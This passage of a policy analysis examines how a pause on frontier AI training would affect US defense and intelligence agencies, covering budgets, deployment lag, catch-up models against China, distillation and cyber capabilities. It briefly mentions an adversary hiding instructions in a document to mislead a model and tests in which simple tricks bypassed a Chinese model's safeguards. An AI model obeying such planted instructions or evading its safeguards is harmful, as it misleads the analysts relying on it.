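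| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centers and chips that can run existing models |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Unknown, because the details are secret |
| Extra money for Pace-Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | Software for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

No line buys a future model as such. The infrastructure request comes closest. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives a lower figure of $29.5 billion for the "AI Arsenal", a program of government-owned data centers and chips, and the published documents don't explain how the two amounts relate. Stanley told Congress that the AI Arsenal would have three tiers:

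- National centers of 100 megawatts or more would train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data.
- Regional centers of 10 megawatts or more would fine-tune models for particular commands, for example on local dialects in intercepted speech.
- Portable units of up to one megawatt would run models close to the fighting, even without a network connection.

Under a moratorium, the portable units could keep operating because they only run models. Much of the regional fine-tuning would probably fit under even MIRI's strict limits. The national centers would lose the purpose Stanley described. If each of Nvidia's H100 chips takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 100-megawatt center could power some 70,000 of them. By MIRI's figures for that chip, such a center would reach the draft agreement's upper limit for training a new model in about four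 hours.

The national centers would still be useful for inference, and Stanley has worried publicly about having too little capacity for it. He also testified that the department should use commercial innovation rather than compete with it. Private companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, almost nine times the Pentagon's request. The department's own models would therefore be more likely to specialize in classified data than to compete with the next ChatGPT.

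The assumption of progress is more explicit in the drone request. Senator Joni Ernst, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, said that funding for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group would rise from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Most of the drone money buys equipment, defenses and logistics, but $4.5 billion is for software that lets drones work together. One part of that software is "intent-based tasking", in which an operator states a goal and the drones work out the steps. The Pentagon expects it to mature while units are already testing it on real systems. If the software didn't mature, the Pentagon would own many drones that needed more operators than planned. It is uncertain whether a moratorium would cause that, because the budget doesn't tie the software to frontier models.

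Contracts are harder to examine than budgets. The prices and terms of the agreements with eight companies for the classified networks don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money pays for later models. More is known about Maven. Stanley told a House hearing, transcribed in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, that the Pentagon buys it as "software as a service". The customer pays for a running system that the supplier maintains and improves. Without new language models, the Pentagon would still receive the maps, data connections, repairs and security updates.

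From fiscal year 2028, the heads of the Pentagon's acquisition portfolios must also reserve money for upgrades in an "Innovation Insertion Increment". Holland & Knight describes it as a fund for new software and replacement components, but gives no amount. The officials who set it up expected useful upgrades to exist by then, but these could be better sensors or databases rather than better AI models.

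### An option on progress, or a plan that needs it?

A contract for access to AI models can work like a financial option. The buyer pays for models that are useful today and for the right to newer versions if they appear. If none appear, the buyer has overpaid somewhat, because part of the price was for upgrades, but can still use the current models. Upgrade dependence is more serious when the buyer, like the convoy planners, pays now for something that won't work until a better model arrives.

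Most of the plans and purchases in the public evidence could make use of better models but don't depend on them. GenAI.mil, Maven and the upgrade fund would all deliver something under a freeze. Training at the national centers, the later stages of Agent Network and the target set for Open Arsenal seem more dependent on progress, though the Pentagon would still have working data centers and usable software without it. The evidence therefore shows that officials expect better models, but mostly doesn't establish that what they have bought depends on them. Carchidi similarly notes that the strategy assumes private research will continue at its present pace and the military will adopt the results.

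However, budgets could miss the most serious cases. Hegseth's strategy has classified annexes, and NSPM-11 also called for one. Staffing decisions may matter even more than these annexes. If a command stops training junior planners because it expects AI agents to replace them in 2028, its plan will fail without better models, and no budget line for AI would show it.

### Faster updates and shorter tests

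The 30-day rule has drawn criticism from inside the armed forces. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a Navy lieutenant who works on acquisition, reports that security authorization routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The services also don't have to accept each other's results. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts engine faults, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start over. The Army may need separate approvals to use the same model at a base and in the field.

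To meet a 30-day limit, officials would have to test much faster, reuse earlier results or skip steps. Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Courtney objects that the board reacts to obstacles one at a time, when the services need a permanent way to accept one another's approvals. He proposes levels of certification and common standards of evidence.

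Hegseth had already written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department did promise "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, and in April Robert Malpass, a deputy to Stanley, praised the test team's work on safety and reliability. Neither said how long a test would take or what result would stop a deployment. Hegseth's argument is reasonable for a tool that drafts memos, where a bad update wastes an afternoon and the user can go back to the old version. It is much weaker for targeting, where operators have to learn each new model's mistakes while using it.

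Frequent updates also tie the Pentagon more closely to the few companies that can supply them. Nguyen, writing about AI in general, describes a technology that the government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". The administration's answer is several suppliers, interchangeable parts and contracts that forbid interference. These measures should protect an agency in a dispute with one company, but they do less to reduce the work of each update, because every new model brings another round of testing and retraining, often with the supplier's help.

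A freeze would relieve much of this pressure. A six-month authorization is a serious problem when the model is out of date by the end of it. If no successor were coming, testers could take the six months, and the Navy would have more reason to trust the Air Force's findings, since both would use the same model for years.

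## How far behind the frontier are the models in government use?

How soon a training freeze would affect an agency depends on how old its models are when training stops. Deployment lag is the time between a model's public release and its availability on a given government network. The lag ranged from under a month to nearly a year for models that reached American government networks in 2025 and 2026. Secret networks did not always have the longest lag, and at least one agency reportedly had a model before the public did.

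### From public release to a classified network

A soldier is not allowed to paste an unpublished supply plan into the public version of ChatGPT. Before a commercial model can handle such material, somebody has to install a separate copy, get it approved, test it and connect it to the systems where people work. These jobs overlap, and each can delay the others.

A cloud company usually installs the model, most often Microsoft (Azure) or Amazon (AWS). Both run isolated data centers for unclassified government work, and others with no internet connection for secret and top-secret work. Those data centers need chips that can run the model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a shortage of Nvidia's newest superchips had kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies that use classified clouds from testing or using the latest versions of ChatGPT, a delay that waiving paperwork would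 not shorten.

Officials must then approve the system for a particular kind of data. A program called FedRAMP does this for the whole federal government, and the Pentagon adds its own scale of Impact Levels. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes Level 5 as the highest authorization for sensitive data that is not classified. Level 6 covers secret material, and the Department of War agreements with eight companies extend to a Level 7. An agency that builds an application on an approved cloud inherits part of the approval. AWS advertises that agencies therefore don't have to start the compliance work from scratch, but Courtney's figure of three to six months for military authorizations suggests that plenty of work remains.

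A former defense official told Tucker that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, is building the environment for GenAI.mil while the NSA tests it for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. According to The Decoder, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, has set up a task force to assess how commercial models could run safely on the most secret networks.

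Integration is the last step, and engineers have to repeat it for every new model. They have to find out who may see which files, then enforce those limits on the model. Even a routine upgrade can break working software. Microsoft warns government customers that GPT-5.1 does not reason before answering unless a program turns reasoning on, so a program written for an earlier reasoning model may need new code.

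The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT shows how long this process can take even for unclassified work. Work on it began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to open in early July, but it opened on August 31. There is no schedule for the classified networks. When the Pentagon announced its agreements with the eight companies in May, it was unclear when their models would become available on those networks, according to *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026).

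### The lag, model by model

Companies publish enough dates to calculate the lag for five models.

| Model | Public release | Where it arrived | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | AWS top-secret cloud | January 13, 2025 | Up to 207 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | AWS, approved for Impact Levels 4 and 5 | May 23, 2025 | 337 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | AWS secret cloud | November 22, 2025 | 54 days |
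| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | Azure secret and top-secret clouds | January 15, 2026 | 35 days |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | AWS unclassified government cloud | June 3, 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | AWS, approved for Impact Levels 4 and 5 | June 25, 2026 | 112 days |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise for government users | By August 4, 2026 | 26 days or less |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | Azure unclassified government cloud | September 9, 2026 | 62 days |

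Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the top-secret cloud in January 2025, according to AWS News Feed (2025). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) dates its approval for sensitive unclassified military data to May, four months later, so a higher classification doesn't always mean a longer wait. (If AWS installed the revised model that Anthropic released under the same name in October 2024, the lag to the top-secret cloud was 83 days.) AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) announced a government version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for secret work within two months of the public release. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) records the shortest lag to a classified cloud in the table and attributes it to customer requests for faster access.

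Each lag is for one model on one supplier's cloud, so these dates don't establish a steady acceleration. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reported the public launch of GPT-5.4 in March, and AWS (2026) offered it to government customers 90 days later. That was slower than GPT-5.2 on Azure, although the AWS system was unclassified. The release date for GPT-5.6 also depends on what counts as release. Microsoft (2026) put the model on general sale on July 9, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reported that about 20 organizations approved by Washington received it on June 26. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, found it open to government users by August 4, while Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents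 and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced it for Azure Government five weeks after that.

Not every user of a government cloud is allowed to use every model on it. GPT-5.4 was on the AWS government cloud for 22 days before AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced its military approval. In the same month, AWS (2026) made Claude Opus 4.8 available without listing it among the newly approved models. AWS (2026) added Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, after the Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products.

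Most of these dates come from vendors, which have an incentive to publicize only quick arrivals, so the typical lag is probably longer than the table suggests. No public date exists for the arrival of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 on a secret or top-secret network. The Pentagon also doesn't appear to have disclosed which versions of ChatGPT and Grok it added to GenAI.mil, its most widely used AI service, so outsiders can't calculate the lag for either product there. Gemini is better documented. Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that users got full access to Gemini 3.1 Pro in April after several weeks with a preview version.

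### A reserve of past progress

For a freeze, the age of the models in use matters more than how long they took to arrive. A model can arrive quickly and then stay for a long time. GPT-5.2 was five weeks old when Microsoft put it on the classified clouds, and it was still the OpenAI model listed for them in a product roadmap that Sanfilippo (2024) updated on August 9, 2026. Newer models may have arrived by then, but if none had, analysts there were using an eight-month-old model a month after GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

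Suppose a network always runs a model that is eight months old, and all training stops today. The moratorium would not affect the network for the first eight months, because the models it was due to receive already exist. After four months it would be running a model released four months before the halt, and after eight months it would be running today's newest model. From the ninth month, it would miss models that nobody had been allowed to train. After 20 months, its users would be a year behind where they would otherwise have been.

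The agency could also install today's newest model as soon as testers approved it. It would then be ahead of its usual schedule for much of those eight months, but would run out of newer models sooner. Either way, the agency has the same eight-month reserve and can use it only once.

If the Pentagon complied with its 30-day rule, it would have only about a month of past progress left to absorb when training stopped, so updating faster would make it feel a freeze sooner. A slower agency misses more progress while training continues, but it could keep upgrading for longer after a halt, provided suppliers were willing to install existing models and it had the chips to run them. If the CIA still lacked the superchips that the newest ChatGPT needs, it would have to get them before it could use that model, even after training had stopped.

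### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

Much of the gap between government and private users has little to do with the age of the model. The official who spoke to Vincent in September 2026 reported needing four hours at work for what takes 20 minutes at home. Using Claude at home may account for some of the difference, but the official's complaints were all about tools. GenAI.mil had no API, so other software could not send its models questions and use the answers, and the official could not build agents there.

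A staff officer asked to reconcile 40 spreadsheets of spare parts could have an agent open each file, compare the entries and write up the mismatches. If the model is available only through a chat window, the officer has to upload the files, copy each answer and paste it into the next document. A newer model would write better answers, but the officer would still have to do the same amount of copying.

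Other accounts of GenAI.mil are more favorable. Staff had built many agents on it by April, and a user who reviewed the site in DefenseScoop said it had API access and custom agents. The official may not have had those features, or may have wanted agents that could act in other programs, which a custom chat assistant can't do. ChatGPT's military version launched with chat, file handling and custom assistants, and the Pentagon promised more features.

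The twelvefold figure is also one person's estimate, and people judge such savings badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. A fair test would give the same staff an old and a new model, each with and without good tools, and time all four combinations. No agency has published the results of such a test. Still, a few months of model progress is unlikely to explain most of a twelvefold gap, and the tools lag further behind than the models do. On September 9, 2026, Microsoft brought both GPT-5.6 and a service for building agents to its unclassified government cloud. The model had been on general sale for two months, while Microsoft had sold a version of the agent service to ordinary customers since May 2025.

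A Pentagon office worker might benefit more from an email connection and a working agent, both still possible under a freeze, than from the next model.

### Getting more from a frozen model

An agency that had used up its reserve could still get better results by devoting more compute to each answer. Some models on government clouds already allow this. AWS (2026) offers Claude Opus 4.8 with four settings for how long the model reasons, and higher settings cost more and take longer.

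On one test of coding ability, extra inference was worth about four months of progress. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model solved 77.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The score rose to 82 percent when the model made several attempts at each problem and a program chose the best one. That gain of 4.8 points was slightly larger than the model's 4.5-point lead over its predecessor, which Anthropic had released four months earlier with a score of 72.7 percent.

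An intelligence agency couldn't count on the same gain from repeated attempts in all its work. When a model repairs code, software can run the program and discard the attempts that fail. Nobody can test an assessment of a foreign leader's intentions that way, so an analyst with five drafts would still have to choose among them. Repeated attempts also need chips, which the classified clouds have been short of.

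Better tools and agents might bring larger gains, though few figures exist. The Army corps saved time on its operations order, but nobody measured how much of that saving was due to the software around the models.

Fine-tuning on classified data could give a model knowledge that no commercial successor would have, such as the names of a foreign navy's radar systems. No agency has published a measurement of how much this helps. The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026) describes the risk that secret information can become embedded in the model. A model trained on reports from a human source might reveal something about that source to a user who had clearance for the network but not for those reports. The agency could keep a separate fine-tuned copy for each group of users, but it would then have to test and approve each copy. Fine-tuning would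 matter more if new models stopped coming, but the workforce for it seems small. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told Fortune (2026) that perhaps 100 or 200 people inside the intelligence agencies care deeply about how to use secret data with AI.

A moratorium might forbid some of these improvements. Fine-tuning is the most likely to be forbidden, since MIRI's draft limits it and the Sanders–Casar bill is unclear about it. Extra inference involves no training, but an agency that had to power down unverified chips under MIRI's draft could make fewer attempts per question. Both proposals would allow an email connector, but they might not allow a powerful agent. If new tools let an old model automate AI research or break into computers, the bill's ban on "precursor" systems could apply even if the agency hadn't trained anything.

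### Time to test, and what it is worth

GPT-5.4 on AWS shows what agencies would gain from a slower pace. Reviewers spent the spring checking the model, which was about to be superseded when it received military approval on June 25, 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first outside partners the next day and put it on general sale two weeks later.

Under a freeze, the work of testing a model would stay useful for years. Testers could run the model through a long exercise, see where it invented facts, and use the results in training courses. They could also test for rare failures, such as a mistake that appears once in 10,000 questions, which takes far more trials than a 30-day schedule allows.

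Agencies would need their suppliers to keep the old model running, and suppliers currently decide how long to do so. Microsoft scheduled the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for retirement from Azure Government on March 31, 2026, while some commercial customers could keep it until October. A company with nothing newer to sell would have less reason to withdraw a model, but an agency would be wise to have its contract guarantee continued access.

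None of this happens automatically. A department that now skips tests to save time might skip them during a freeze because the model seems familiar after years of use. Adversaries would also have longer to study the same model. If a hostile intelligence service found a way to hide instructions in a document that led an American model to the wrong conclusion, it could keep using the trick until somebody noticed, whereas today the next upgrade might remove the weakness by accident.

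Rivals could use the same methods. China's armed forces could add tools to Chinese models, fine-tune them on their own secrets and train officers on versions that no longer changed. The side that did this faster would gain from a mutual freeze. Aaron Estes, a former US defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to speed of deployment, access to operational data and integration with command systems. He thinks an opponent who is better at those things can quickly cancel out a three-month lead in models. That makes weak tools a bigger handicap under a freeze than they are now, when the Pentagon can hope that the next model will make up for its own.

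### Models that nobody has released

The lag is convenient to measure from a model's public release, but developers finish models before they sell them. Breaking Defense (2026) cited reports in May that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, which was not yet publicly available, despite the administration's attempt to ban the company's products. If those reports are correct, the NSA's deployment lag for Mythos, measured from public release, was negative. An NSA official would not tell Defense One (2026) which models the agency uses or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. Access to an unreleased model could mean using it on the developer's computers, running a copy on a government network, or receiving it only to test the security of classified systems.

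A moratorium would need rules for models that are finished but unreleased. If they count as existing models, agencies have a larger reserve than public release dates suggest, and companies have a reason to finish as many training runs as they can before the deadline. MIRI's draft seems to treat them this way, because its main limits apply to training runs and it doesn't withdraw models that predate the agreement. If governments instead banned the use of unreleased models, an agency that already relied on one would lose a working service, which a pause in training is supposed to avoid. The Sanders–Casar bill would require approval before deployment, so an unreleased model might go unused until the new department ruled on it.

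Negotiators could also let governments use these models while keeping them from the public. Intelligence agencies would probably prefer this option, but each country would have to guess how many months of unreleased progress the other had made when training stopped.

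## What would an agency lose if a rival kept training?

If a country stopped training models while a rival continued, its agencies would lose nothing on the first day, because they would still have their existing models. If those were the best in the world, they would stay the best until the rival caught up. How soon that happened would depend partly on the capability lead, meaning how many months the country's best models were ahead of the rival's. The damage would also vary by task, and a cyber unit would probably notice it long before a logistics office did.

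### Three months or seven?

Published estimates put Chinese models three to eight months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives each model a single score for general capability. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at the hacking ability of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They put the best such model in October, China's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. In December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months behind.

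Part of the difference comes from timing. Epoch AI's figure is an average over several years, and the newest models in its comparison appear to date from December 2025. Raschka measured the gap on a single day. He took Kimi's score on a general index and found that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached it 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's parameters came out on November 4, but it then grew by a day every day, and it will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. An estimate made on release day therefore makes open models look closer to proprietary ones than they usually are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

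The measured lag also depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the same model matched an American one only five months older on short hacking tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a similar split. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from December in general ability and one from February in cyber.

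Public tests may also make followers look better than they are, since developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for the scores Raschka used, his estimate of three months would be closer to six. Private tests may overstate the gap, according to the same analysis, because testers often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

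All these estimates cover released models, and laboratories in both countries may have better unreleased ones. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind, which is a fair summary of the evidence. A lag of three to seven months is a reasonable range for estimating what an agency would lose in a halt.

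### How long a halted leader would stay ahead

A leader that stops training with a seven-month lead may not have seven months before a rival catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates the catch-up time, which is how long a follower that keeps training needs to reach a leader that has stopped. Each month in his model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, and copying what the leader has already worked out closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap.

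Copying slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. A follower that closes a tenth of the gap each month gains one unit when it is ten units behind, but only a tenth of a unit when it is one unit behind. After that, it has to rely on its own research.

Once the leader halts, a gap of size G shrinks at the rate *a* + δG. If the gap was G₀ at the moment of the halt, it reaches zero after

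T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u) months, where u = δG₀/*a*.

The number u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, copying supplies 80 percent of its progress.

Suppose both countries improve by one unit a month and the follower is seven units behind, which gives the leader a seven-month lead. If copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, its own research adds 0.2 units a month and copying adds 0.8. Then δ is 0.8 divided by 7, or about 0.114. The catch-up time is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, divided by 0.114, which is 14 months. With no copying, the follower covers the seven units at one unit a month and catches up in seven months.

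| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Catch-up time, three-month lead | Catch-up time, seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 7 months |
| 80 percent | 6 months | 14 months |
| 94 percent | 9 months | 21 months |

A leader would therefore prefer a rival that depends on copying. Even then, in the 14-month case, the follower closes about two-thirds of the gap in the first seven months. An agency that relied on its models being much better than the rival's would lose most of that advantage well before the rival caught up.

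Nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress comes from copying. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, judges that the follower is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader who stopped. Gan calculated that for both to be true, copying must supply 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. In his full model, a country that halts alone has 12 months before its rival overtakes it, but he assumed that limit, so the model isn't independent evidence for it. Gan calls his inputs illustrative, not estimates of what any country can do. His scenario starts with AI that can already automate machine learning engineering.

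The real catch-up time could well be shorter. Ho (2026) reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute would work at about a third of the leader's speed. The follower in his main example works at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. For followers at 27 and 42 percent, still six months behind, he calculates catch-up times of 9.1 and 7.6 months. A Chinese government that pooled its companies' chips might catch up sooner. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated around six months for an American pause without China, which is about what the formula gives for a six-month lead with no copying.

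### Slowing down, and speeding up first

A government might slow its companies down without stopping them. In Gan's model, the leader can't lose its lead if it still moves at least as fast as the follower would through its own research, without copying. This is because the follower's gains from copying shrink to nothing as the gap closes. A slower leader eventually loses the lead unless it reaches the end of the race first.

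In the seven-month example with 80 percent copying, the follower's own research adds 0.2 units a month. If the leader cut its speed from one unit a month to half a unit, the gap would shrink from seven units toward 2.6 and stay there. If the leader later had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in eight months instead of 14. If the leader instead cut its speed to a tenth of a unit a month, the follower would overtake it after about 19 months. Gan's more detailed simulation gives a similar result. A leader that cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from the normal 50 percent to half a percent falls behind after about 20 months.

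The lead could also grow before a halt. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but nobody has published a similar estimate for a Chinese company. If the leader in the example doubled its speed and the follower's own research stayed at the same pace, the gap would grow from seven units to about 11 in six months. Copying would limit that growth somewhat, because a larger gap leaves more to copy. A halt at that point would leave the follower about 18 months behind.

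But a follower can also use AI to speed up its research once its own models are good enough. If its research then doubled in speed, the 18 months would fall to about 13. The follower would then pass the frozen leader while its own research was speeding up. For an agency under a unilateral halt, this is a worse prospect than any of the catch-up times, because the damage keeps growing after the rival has caught up.

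### Copying the leader's answers

Much of the worry about copying concerns distillation, in which developers train one model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. They send the stronger model many questions, then train their own model on its answers and the reasoning it shows. They don't need the stronger model's parameters, so the method works on models that run only on the owner's computers.

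In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) considers distillation a major reason the American lead has shrunk. On Arena, a public leaderboard, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. He also cites a 2023 Stanford experiment in which researchers spent $600 to reproduce a frontier model's way of following instructions. The $600 covered only the imitation, because they started from a model that Meta had already trained. Lohn says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all accused Chinese companies of training on their models' answers, and that it isn't clear whether any American law forbids it.

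Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers do much of the work themselves. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes the strength of that model, released in the summer of 2026, to scaling up data, algorithms and training environments. It describes an earlier Chinese success, DeepSeek R1, as a very quick switch to a new kind of model. The skills gained through distillation may also be uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* raises the possibility that distillation explains why the model is weak at hacking despite being strong in general. That would make sense, since a student model can't learn much about hacking from a teacher model that refuses to answer questions about it.

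A training moratorium that leaves existing models in service also leaves them open to copying through distillation, and a model that no longer changes is an easier target. The leading country's companies could restrict access, as Anthropic did in April when it gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected users. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to arrange a period of exclusive access to new models before companies release them to the public. In Gan's model, the follower catches up in 12 months. Halving the rate of copying would add about three months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would add a month and a half, so neither measure would preserve the leader's advantage through a halt lasting years.

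A spy who stole the parameters of the best American model would close the whole gap at once, which formulas that assume a steady rate of copying don't allow for. Lohn points out that when a company withholds a model, China can find out what the model can do only by stealing it.

### What a few months are worth in cyber

Cyber is the only military task for which good public experiments show how older and newer models differ. AISI gave several models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, that each tested one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. The Chinese GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model nearly seven months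 older.

Long attacks are closer to what a military cyber unit does, so the larger gap may be more relevant, although AISI considers it weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks for testing such attacks. The networks also have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond. The followers were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, an American model cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. A unit that can make 40 attempts for the price of one may make up for some lack of skill, at least where it can tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

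Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview shows how a lead of this size can help defenders. The company announced it in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Exploits are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Trusted defenders received the model early and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model anyone could download, had strong abilities of the same kind. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

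American defenders had about five months to find and fix flaws before a freely available model could do similar work. A country that stopped training alone would give up the next such head start, and once a rival overtook it, the rival would get the later ones. Chinese units could then search the software on an American base for flaws that the base's own frozen models could not find. Chinese defenders would also be repairing flaws that American units had hoped to use.

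Having the newest model matters less for much of cyber defense. Lohn told the commission that most major intrusions have come from lapses such as default passwords and unencrypted data. An existing model can look for those. He also thinks writing a fix is easier than getting it installed, because some systems can't be restarted and a bad update can crash the computers it was meant to protect. Until the fix is installed, attackers can study it to find the flaw. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 with Firefox, the web browser. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that the developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. An army that takes weeks to install updates is exposed to such an attack even if it has the best model.

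There is less evidence from actual conflict. In a case Lohn describes, a Chinese attacker linked about twenty AI models to carry out a series of real intrusions with ordinary tools. The attacker used Anthropic's models, so a lead in capability doesn't help much if a rival can use the same models. In April Lohn called the danger of a large boost to Chinese hacking more hypothetical than realized. By June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned of the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of AI-assisted threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning as an admission that nobody can keep such abilities from hostile actors any longer.

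### Analysis, planning and drones

For other military tasks nothing comparable to AISI's tests is public, so estimates have to start from how the work is done.

An intelligence analyst who asks which of two hundred messages mention a shipment needs a model that translates well and doesn't invent facts. Current models already translate well, so a rival with a better model would gain mainly from fewer invented facts. But the analyst's advantage over her counterpart in Beijing depends mostly on having intercepted the right messages, and a better model can't make up for missing ones. A better model would matter more for problems that require long reasoning over many uncertain reports, such as working out from supply movements whether an exercise is cover for an attack. It is hard to say how much more, because an agency may not learn for years, if ever, whether such a judgment was right.

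Planning staffs would keep the large gains they have already made with existing models. If an American corps can write an operations order in six weeks, a Chinese staff with a better model might finish in four, but the order would still have to reach units, and those units would still need fuel and ammunition. Speed matters more in a fast battle, when a headquarters has minutes to revise its plan. A rival could gain there if its model made so few mistakes that officers no longer had to check each step. A lead of several years could plausibly make a model that reliable, but a lead of three months probably wouldn't.

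Autonomous weapons depend least directly on frontier models, which small drones can't run onboard. A drone's success depends on its camera, its battery and whether it can keep flying when the enemy jams its radio. The rival's newest model would help earlier, by writing and testing the drone's software. If Chinese engineers could adapt to a new form of jamming in a day and American engineers needed a week, American forces would suffer greater losses. But building ten times as many drones might matter more than adapting faster, and no published test separates the two effects.

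### Better models or better use of them?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organizational change, more than capability, will determine how fast AI has its effects. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, an armed force could fall some months behind a rival in models and lose little, provided it was better at using them.

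Even people who worry about the lead accept part of this. Elbaum says a military edge requires access to frontier models, but that the armed forces must also integrate, test and deploy them.

Research on China's armed forces gives some support to the same view. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese defense experts worried about data, communications networks and whether commanders could trust AI systems. Better language models would not remove most of those obstacles. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that universities and smaller private companies were winning work alongside state-owned arms makers. The military is therefore buying from many kinds of supplier,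 but a contract doesn't show that soldiers use the product. Both studies cover a period before Chinese models reached their present level.

China may have an advantage in adoption that doesn't depend on having the most capable models. Lohn thinks American companies are trying to build the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese companies are trying to reach the most users with free models that are good enough. A military can copy an open-weight model onto a closed network without asking the developer, adapt it to its own files and keep it for as long as it likes. The Pentagon spent half a year replacing Claude after a dispute with its supplier. A Chinese unit that had downloaded Kimi could have kept using it through a similar dispute.

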